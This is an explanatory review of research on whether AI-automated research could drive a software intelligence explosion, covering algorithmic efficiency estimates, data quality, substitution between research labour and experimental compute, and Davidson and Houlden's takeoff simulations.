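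Actual algorithms lie between the two equations. Using Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of compute, but would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. These figures imply doubling times of about seven months and 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, which can happen only once.

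The progress that does not depend on scale may be even smaller. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. Excluding the twofold gain would reduce the 2.6-fold improvement over eleven years to about 1.3-fold.

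Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but point out that growing compute may have been the reason. Developers who expected to have more hardware every year had good reason to look for methods that worked best at large scale. Researchers with a fixed amount of hardware might look for different methods, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If AI systems could redirect research in this way, rapid progress might still be possible on fixed hardware. The historical data provide little evidence of how well that would work, since the leading companies have never had to make do with fixed hardware for long.

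Forethought adds that larger training runs may make new sets of improvements possible. If so, past progress at small scales is a poor guide to how much progress researchers could make at a much larger but fixed scale, which could be more or less than past progress suggests. For instance, researchers might have many more useful algorithms to discover if an explosion began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP than if it began at 10^27.

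Ho gives scale dependence considerable weight but does not think it settles the matter, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way and leave out post-training, where much recent progress has taken place. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models often solve too few. But no one has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute the way Gundlach and colleagues did for transformers.

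### Better data

A gain of tenfold a year would have made training about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Ho finds this hard to explain by design alone, since the two models are not that different. He thinks better data explains most of the improvement, and cites Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) as the best version of this argument.

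Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web pages with little filtering for quality, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions to raise its benchmark scores as far as possible. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark includes them. Comparing their test scores therefore shows a large gain in efficiency, but some of it comes from training on material closer to the tests. Ho thinks this calls for slightly more scepticism about fast progress, but not much, because what models learn does carry over to other tasks.

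Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to measure how much model design and data each contributed to progress. They compared GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, an open model with newer components throughout. They also compared OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about nine billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, with much larger modern collections such as UltraFineWeb, whose creators trained a classifier to select useful text. The newer data contributed most of the improvement, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered much less.

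Gundlach and colleagues could not have detected progress from better data, because they trained and tested all their models on the same web text. They took a threefold gain from the literature. Most older web datasets there are within a factor of three of each other, although the creators of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain. Better data could also explain some of the remaining 6.5-fold gap between their total and the 22,000-fold estimate.

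Some gains from data depend partly on which compute is counted. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with only 3% of its training compute, an apparent gain of more than thirtyfold. But that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities without necessarily helping a company go beyond them. It can't fully explain fast progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very high rates of progress.

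If data has driven most of the progress, fixed hardware may be less of an obstacle than the scale-dependence results suggest. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than algorithms that need larger training runs. But the kind of data matters. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time boost, and one paper that Forethought cites finds that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful about data for post-training, because companies are only beginning to learn how to build good reinforcement learning environments, and AI systems could help design new ones.

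## Whether research labour can replace experimental compute

If AI systems did the research, a company could have a thousand times more research labour than today, but no more chips for experiments until it bought them. How much faster research would go depends on the elasticity of substitution (sigma) between research labour and experimental compute. Some calibrations do not model this substitution. Tadepalli, for example, leaves it out, but notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour and so hold back progress.

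### The ceiling on research effort

In the CES function, set labour, experimental compute and research effort to one at today's levels. If compute stays at one while labour L grows, effort is

E = [a × L^rho + (1 − a)]^(1/rho)

where a is the weight on labour. When rho is negative, which means that sigma is below one, L^rho shrinks towards zero as L grows. Only the compute term is left, so effort can never exceed

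E_max = (1 − a)^(1/rho)

With equal weights and a rho of −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited number of researchers could raise research effort no more than 32-fold. The table gives results for other values of rho, also with equal weights.

| rho | sigma | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
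| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

A tenfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 2.8 if rho is −0.2 and by 3.2 if rho is zero. It would take very good data to distinguish these two cases, even though a rho of −0.2 limits research effort to 32 times today's level and a rho of zero implies no limit.

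The ceiling is also sensitive to the weights. At a rho of −0.2, it is 32 if compute has half the weight, 7.6 if compute has two-thirds, and 243 if compute has one-third. Because the rate of progress depends on effort raised to the power lambda, a 32-fold increase in effort would speed up progress only 5.7-fold if lambda were 0.5.

Researchers at Epoch AI used a similar argument against a software intelligence explosion. They took a sigma of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing and concluded that an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reconstructs the argument with a rho of −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about six. He reports that economists' estimates of rho range from −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 2 to 100, but those estimates are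 all for activities other than AI research.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of sigma for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in all, one per company per year. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest combination of labour and compute that will produce the research it wants. With a CES function, this implies

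log(C/L) = sigma × log(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage of a researcher and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers. A company with a sigma of 0.5 would buy 3.2 times as much compute per researcher, so compute would take a smaller share of its budget. With a sigma of 2, it would buy 100 times as much, and compute's share would grow. Sigma is therefore the slope of the line that relates compute per researcher to relative prices.

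Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when they allow for uncertainty in the data. This would make the two strong substitutes. Limited compute would then put no ceiling on progress, and whether progress accelerated after full automation would depend on whether r was above one.

They then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute, with a constant to allow for extrapolation from smaller experiments. The estimate of sigma fell to −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements,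 so extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

The result reverses because the two versions imply opposite price trends. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on wages. Raw compute became much cheaper, so its growing share suggests that companies were using it to replace labour. But training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spent a growing share on experiments even as experiments became more expensive, they probably couldn't easily replace them with labour.

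Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. The baseline has better data, but adding training compute to the regression drastically changed the estimate of sigma, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were correct.

The near-frontier estimate, however, has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no history of research compute. They set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. After it cancels out, the estimate of sigma depends only on how headcount varied with relative prices at a given level of training compute, which is little evidence of whether companies could have replaced experiments with people.

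The baseline estimate is also less certain than its standard error implies. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it is no longer clearly above one. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below one. Taken literally, it would cap research effort, though at a high level, about 325 times today's with equal weights.

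Higher wages may also not be what causes companies to use more compute. If researchers learn to make better use of compute, companies may both pay them more and give them more compute, which would look like substitution in the data. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages for skilled workers, which affect what a company pays but probably not how it does research. The estimates barely changed, at 2.77 and 0.13. But four companies is a very small sample for this kind of analysis, and the companies may not have acted on the prices in the data, because fast hiring has costs beyond wages and large buyers may get discounts on chips. The data also don't account for differences in researchers' ability, so they can't show what would happen if researchers became smarter or faster.

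Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and would like companies to run experiments that give teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be cheaper with AI labour. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But a doubling may be too small to estimate sigma. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the researchers would multiply effort by 1.33 if rho were −1, by 1.40 if it were −0.2 and by 1.41 if it were zero, and no manager could tell the last two apart.

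### What companies spend on experiments

Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, use a small part of the compute for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. Final runs cost about $500 million. The $5 billion combines $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training with an estimated $2 billion for research, because it is not known how OpenAI separates the two.

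Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Final training runs accounted for 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one model family, and drops to about 12% without it. The rest of the companies' R&D compute spending covers experiments of various sizes, but also synthetic data and models that were never released.

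These figures differ greatly from Whitfill and Wu's assumption. They measured training compute from published models, which mostly reflects final runs, and assumed that research compute was a third of training compute. At OpenAI in 2024, spending on everything else was more than nine times spending on final runs. The gap would not affect their estimates of sigma if the ratio of research to training compute had stayed constant, but there are no figures for earlier years to check this.

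### The Cobb-Douglas correction to r

Ho and Whitfill simplify by assuming that sigma is one instead of estimating it. They give compute two-thirds of the weight in research because they estimate that it makes up two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. Labour gets the remaining third, so when only labour grows, the effective returns are a third of r.

They conclude that dividing by three puts all their estimates below one. This is true of the central values, which fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63. It is almost true of the 90% intervals that Chan and colleagues list, where the highest upper limit, for language models, falls from 3.21 to 1.07. The estimate based on OpenAI's own inputs falls from 0.96 to 0.32, or to between 0.23 and 0.40 if compute's share is anywhere from 59% to 75%. The estimate of 1.3 that counts only OpenAI's staff has to be divided by about four,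 because it also counts progress from growing compute as progress from labour.

The correction assumes that compute's share of spending closely reflects its weight. If the last dollar spent on chips produced more research than the last dollar spent on salaries, a company minimising costs would move money from salaries to chips until both produced the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its weight. If companies choose badly, the share reflects only what they believe about each input's value.

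Greenblatt gives compute less than a two-thirds weight. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, whereas a two-thirds weight implies 4.6 times. This difference explains much of the gap between 0.32 and his labour-only estimate of 0.90.

Compute's share could also be higher than two-thirds. If all of OpenAI's research and development compute outside final training runs counts as experimental, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on experimental compute and $700 million on salaries. Compute's share would then be 87%, and the correction would be more than sevenfold. Including staff equity would lower the share.

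Even a correct weight would hold only at today's mix of inputs, unless sigma is exactly one. If rho is −0.2 and labour now has a weight of one-third, adding 1% more labour increases effort by 0.33% today, but would increase it by only 0.11% after a thousandfold increase in labour. Progress would then accelerate only if r were above nine.

### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Davidson thinks that rho is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. He infers this mainly from the maximum speed-up he thinks extra researchers could produce. He finds it implausible that algorithms would improve less than ten times as fast as now if companies had trillions of superintelligent researchers today, and he doubts that the limit is below 30 times. Such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every part of the software and come up with much better ideas. A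 washing machine factory has few comparable options, so he expects manufacturing data to exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research. His estimate is an informed judgement, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, rather than a measurement. He accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower limit.

He argues that the choice of rho within his range makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The choice seems to matter sooner under the CES function, where 1,000 times today's labour raises effort 10-fold if rho is −0.2 and 32-fold if rho is zero.

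Davidson also argues that substitution becomes easier with time. A factory that suddenly gets many more workers can't use them well until it changes how it operates, and estimates of rho over longer periods are closer to zero. AIs doing research might think quickly enough to reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. Most economic estimates concern adding workers, whereas these AIs would also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one.

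A more basic objection is that better algorithms let a company run more experiments with the same compute. Suppose that doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers a company can run and the number of experiments. A CES function with constant returns then doubles research effort whatever the value of sigma, so the threshold goes back to r = 1. This requires training and inference efficiency to improve together, because experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers mostly use inference compute. If labour and experiments are complements, whichever grows more slowly will limit the gains from the other.

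The argument also fails if experiments have to grow with frontier models. Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms also make final training runs more efficient, so companies would train more capable models and need more demanding experiments to improve them. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen substantially over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. A company with fixed hardware could also train models of constant ability with less and less compute, leaving more for full-size experiments.

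Davidson warns against extrapolating from economic data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Greenblatt points out that AI research covers a much wider range, since compute has already varied by about eight orders of magnitude. If compute per researcher rose by that much, a CES function with equal weights and a rho of −0.4 implies that each researcher used to be about 18 million times less productive than today. With Cobb-Douglas, the factor is 10,000. Ideas were easier to find in the early years, but with a beta of one, even a 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency since then could offset only a factor of 22,000, so a strongly negative rho is hard to reconcile with how much those researchers achieved.

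However, early researchers were working on much smaller models, so they could test their ideas at full size. AI researchers with equally little compute each would be working on models far larger than any they could train as a test. The historical range is therefore evidence against a low sigma for raw compute, but much weaker evidence against a low sigma for near-frontier experiments.

Whether research labour can replace experimental compute depends on how well small experiments predict what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve these methods, but small experiments may reveal little about training runs that keep growing. Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40% after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines such an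 explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware.

### Whether better experiments save compute

One way for AI labour to replace compute is to choose experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute this saves on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI system being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with up to 40 hours of chip time per run. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and budget.

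They compared how much chip time each system and the best expert on each task needed to reach the same score. A system that needs 20 hours of chip time to match the expert's score after 40 has a compute multiplier of two, as if the expert had worked on hardware twice as fast. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of these models' final results has improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

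In a more direct test of trading labour for compute, Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement, and the total cost of a run rose by 53%. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the experiments' descriptions and earlier results, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation would allow.

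These savings came from careful use of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in 540 final submissions, although the human experts produced none either. The tasks also had a clear score, which frontier research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

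TasteVal shows that AI systems can get more out of a fixed amount of compute than the best of a small group of experts, which favours Davidson's view that research labour can replace some compute. But every experiment fits on one chip, and a submission usually takes less than ten minutes to score, so the benchmark doesn't test whether small experiments can guide much larger training runs. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on that question.

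Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent doubling time into two forecasting models, assuming the trend continues and applies to frontier research. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the share of simulations in which better research judgement alone keeps accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration became self-sustaining over most of the plausible range if AI ran the entire laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, it did so only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute currently takes more than twice that share.

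## Forethought's simulation and the threshold at returns of one

If r is above one, progress speeds up after full automation, but r alone doesn't determine by how much or for how long. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate both. They simulated AI progress from the moment a company hands all its research to AI, and asked how many years of progress at the recent pace would happen in one year. The company's hardware stays the same, so all the progress comes from software, which they define to include data, fine-tuning and scaffolding as well as training algorithms.

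### How the simulation works

The simulation uses the Jones equation with a Cobb-Douglas function for research effort, so fixed compute slows research without capping it. If a is the weight on labour, Davidson and Houlden define p as a × lambda and r as p/beta. Doubling research labour overnight would then double the pace of progress p times, and r is the return to labour alone. Each doubling of software changes the length of the next one:

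next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

With their central value of 0.3 for p, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before if r is 2 and 23% more if r is 0.5.

Software also has a limit in this model. After every doubling, the program subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit. A run that starts with r at 2 therefore accelerates for the first half of the doublings and then slows. A run that starts with r at 1.2 accelerates for only the first sixth.

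Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research labour (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For every input except the limit, they spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

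### How they chose the ranges

The initial speed-up depends on what full automation means. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Five AI researchers surveyed about this case gave overall estimates that imply software progress would be about 10 times as fast. Their separate estimates for each source of the speed-up implied 28 times. An estimate based on how much researchers would slow down with less compute gives 21 times, and the simulation's own equation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements by then.

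Their range for r starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which they adjusted five times:

| Adjustment | Basis | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled, because better training also makes models more capable | Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, studies of human productivity 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Raised by 45% for post-training improvements | Judgement | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter, because compute for experiments stops growing | Judgement | 3 |
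| Multiplied by 9/16, because researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | Two published doubling times for image recognition, 9 and 16 months | 1.7 |
| Reduced by 0.5 for improvements getting harder to find by 2030 | An assumed steady decline towards the limit | 1.2 |

The final range runs from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2.

The result is close to the starting value only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The median r would be 0.6 without the capability adjustment, 1.0 if that adjustment were 1.7 instead of 2, and 1.5 if it were 2.5.

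The cut for experimental compute matters almost as much. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter, partly because Davidson argues that companies can't run many more near-frontier experiments than they used to. They give labour and compute equal weights, so if useful experiments had grown as fast as the research workforce, r should be cut by half, and the median would be 0.8. If the number of useful experiments had not grown at all, r would need no cut, and the median would be 1.6.

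To estimate the limit, Davidson and Houlden compared AI training with human learning. They estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years and assumed that training the first AI to fully automate research would take 10^28 FLOP. Matching human efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold improvement, or 100-fold to a million-fold allowing for uncertainty. They added the gains they thought possible beyond the human level. For example, they guessed that more data would improve learning efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000, better data by 3 to 300, and better learning algorithms by 3 to 30.

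Together, these guesses put the limit 4 to 14 orders of magnitude above human learning. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. Adding the gap between AI and humans gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each order of magnitude as one year of progress.

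The median p of 0.3 comes from multiplying a lambda of 0.6 by a labour weight of one-half. Forethought knows of no good evidence for that value of lambda.

### Results and variants

The simulation counts progress from hardware and software together. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently contributed half of all AI progress, so three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress. They report these probabilities:

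| Progress at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round these to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and trust them to at most one significant figure. They conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major new approach to AI.

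One variant allows for the time needed to train new models. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training runs must become half as long, and the company uses one doubling of software to shorten them. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six. This adjustment changed the probabilities by no more than two percentage points.

In another variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years, starting with a 10% gain. Davidson and Houlden again find that three years of progress in one year is likely, but ten years is unlikely. Progress was noticeably faster than Davidson had expected. In the main model, he had reduced r and the distance to the limit to account for progress before full automation. The gradual variant didn't need those reductions, and removing them sped up the explosion by more than introducing AI gradually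 slowed it.

In both versions, hardware stops growing after full automation. Davidson roughly estimates that continued hardware growth would add between half a year and a year of progress to each year's total.

### Behaviour near r = 1

Without a limit, the Jones equation has a knife-edge at r = 1, with fading growth just below it and infinite efficiency at a finite date (a singularity) just above it. Setting beta to one makes this easy to calculate, because lambda is then equal to r and the growth rate under full automation is

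g_A = g_0 × A^(r − 1)

where g_0 is the growth rate at the start and A starts at one. Unless r is exactly one, the solution is

A(t) = [1 − (r − 1) × g_0 × t]^(−1/(r − 1))

When r is above one, the term in square brackets shrinks to zero at t = 1/[(r − 1) × g_0], and A becomes infinite. The table shows what happens for different values of r if efficiency initially grows at 1.85 log points a year, a rate that would double it in 4.5 months.

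| r | Efficiency after 1 year | Efficiency after 5.4 years | Time to ten doublings | Growth rate after ten doublings | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8-fold | 243-fold | 8.1 years | A quarter of the starting rate | Never |
| 0.9 | 5.5-fold | About 1,000-fold | 5.4 years | Half | Never |
| 1.0 | 6.3-fold | About 22,000-fold | 3.8 years | Unchanged | Never |
| 1.1 | 7.7-fold | Infinite | 2.7 years | Double | 5.4 years |
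| 1.2 | 10-fold | Already infinite | 2.0 years | Four times | 2.7 years |

After 5.4 years, the gain is 1,000-fold if r is 0.9 and infinite if r is 1.1. No historical estimate of r is precise enough to distinguish these two values. Even the chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15.

Over a limited range, however, growth rates vary smoothly as r passes 1. After one year, efficiency is 5.5 times its starting level if r is 0.9 and 7.7 times if r is 1.1. After ten doublings the difference is large, with growth half as fast as at the start in the first case and twice as fast in the second. If r is 1.1, the first ten doublings take half the time to the singularity, and infinitely many more would have to happen in the other half. A limit on software efficiency makes infinitely many doublings impossible.

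The change is even more gradual with Davidson and Houlden's median p of 0.3. After ten doublings, growth would be 21% slower than at the start if r stayed at 0.9, and 21% faster if r stayed at 1.1. By contrast, their range for the initial speed-up spans a factor of 16.

### A tenfold acceleration in 17 months

To reach their figure of about a year and a half for a tenfold acceleration, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, which gave a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01. Every doubling of efficiency then makes growth 31% faster, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which they rounded up to nine. If the first takes 4.5 months, all nine take

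4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

With the same numbers, all remaining doublings, out to infinity, would take less than two more months. The 17-month figure therefore requires r to stay at about 1.4 until just before the equation breaks down.

The figure also depends on the separate values of lambda and beta. With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's lambda of 0.6, efficiency would have to double about 20 times before growth became ten times as fast. That would take 37 months and raise efficiency about a million-fold rather than 512-fold, so software would be much more likely to approach its limit first. Ho and Whitfill themselves say that the empirical work on a software intelligence explosion has so far relied on flawed data and models.

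### Which results depend on the threshold

Some of Davidson and Houlden's results depend little on a feedback loop. If the pace stayed constant after the initial speed-up, three years of progress would happen in one year if the speed-up was above 6, and ten years of progress if it was above 20. Under their range for the speed-up, these cases have probabilities of 60% and 17%, if software can improve without limit. The table compares the full simulation with this simpler calculation.

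| Outcome | Full simulation | Constant pace after the initial speed-up, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within a year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years within a year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years within four months | 12% | 0% |

The close match for a full year is partly a coincidence, because in the simulation an r above one adds some fast runs, while an r below one and the limit on software remove others. The effect of the feedback is clearer in the four-month results. Ten years of progress in four months would require software to improve 60 times as fast as before. This is well beyond the largest initial speed-up, so it can only happen if progress accelerates.

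At the median inputs, progress accelerates very little. Davidson and Houlden convert the limit at four doublings per year of progress, so software has 44 doublings left. An r that starts at 1.2 falls below one after about seven doublings. By then progress is only about 17% faster than it was just after full automation, when it was already eight times as fast as in recent years.

In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Lukas Finnveden changed the inputs one at a time to see which of them produced the main results. He found that r matters somewhat more than the initial speed-up for whether three years of progress happen in one year. This outcome is very likely if r is well above one and very unlikely if r is well below one. If r is near one, the initial speed-up can decide the outcome. The limit matters little, because it is at least six years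 of progress away.

The limit has a much larger effect on the probability of ten years of progress in one year. When Finnveden removed the limit, this probability rose from 18% to about 60%, roughly the chance that r starts above one. Any larger amount of progress was then just as likely, because efficiency goes to infinity in the runs where r starts above one. When he restored the limit and set r to 3.6, the probability was again about 60%, which is the chance that the limit is more than ten years of progress away. Changing the initial speed-up moved the probability by only 5 to 10 percentage points in either direction.

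He also tried keeping r constant until software reached its limit, which gave a 33% chance of ten years of progress in one year. Assuming that r falls steadily as software approaches the limit cuts that chance by almost half. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that a steady fall is a very specific way for returns to decline and that it could be too aggressive or too conservative. In the discussion, Davidson suggested that r could drop below one much earlier. If r started at 4 with the limit 15 orders of magnitude away, the simulation would keep r above one for about 11 of them, but he thought there was a good chance that it would fall below one after only a few.

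### Whether the simulation is too precise

Another commenter in the same discussion argued that the simulation was far more detailed than the evidence justified. The commenter asked why better learning algorithms should improve on the brain by a factor of 3 to 30 and not 300 or three million, since known physical limits barely narrow the range. Much of the evidence for the initial speed-up also comes from five people's guesses. Readers might assume that a long paper with equations and random sampling contains more evidence about the size of an explosion than it does.

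Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and most of the paper's length comes from estimating each input in several ways. Writing out the mathematics lets other people see how the assumptions lead to the results and try their own assumptions, as Finnveden did. He also thought the paper contained real evidence about size. Ten orders of magnitude, for instance, is a very large gain compared with past improvements in machine learning, so r could well fall below one along the way. But he agreed that the estimate of the limit was especially speculative. He had asked various people to guess how large each gain might be, and thought he had probably made the range too narrow. He and Houlden added warnings about guesswork, and he removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its question.

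The criticism most affects the forecasts of faster progress. Finnveden pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so very large gains have happened before. Davidson reran the simulation with the limit up to 16 orders of magnitude above human learning instead of 10, although he thought 16 was too high. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of fifteen years of progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

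## Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model and forecasts checked against 2020 to 2025

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation on the day AI takes over all AI research. An older and larger model, from Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, covers the years leading up to that day. Davidson used it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to automate all of it, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. His median estimate was about three years. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and took several inputs from a forecast published in 2020, so those inputs can now be compared with some years of data.

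### The biological anchors report

That earlier forecast was Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, usually known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She used biology for reference points, such as the amount of computation a human brain does in a lifetime. She then forecast when a developer could afford that much compute, which depended on three trends:

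- The compute needed to train a system of given ability would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved.
- The amount of compute a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years.
- Spending on the largest training run would climb to about $200 billion and then grow by only 3% a year.

Cotra's forecast for algorithms was deliberately cautious. A study of image recognition had found that the training compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers can quickly test ideas on image recognition, but not on a system that no one has trained. Her median date for transformative AI was 2053. In 2022 she moved her estimate to 2040, according to Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

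### How Davidson's model works

Davidson kept Cotra's central assumption, that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce this amount. He added the effect of AI on research and on the economy before it reaches human level. The model follows the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × compute per dollar × dollars spent

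At each time step, this number determines what share of tasks AI can perform. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP, measured in 2020 algorithms, and all of them at 10^36. AI takes over a task if there is also enough hardware to replace the people doing it, and in the model there usually is. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the three CES functions that the newly automated tasks then feed into, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The output of these functions determines how much money, hardware and algorithmic efficiency the next time step starts with.

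Human investment also speeds up at a point Davidson calls "wake-up", when companies and governments recognise how much AI could be worth. He guessed that this would happen once AI could automate 6% of tasks.

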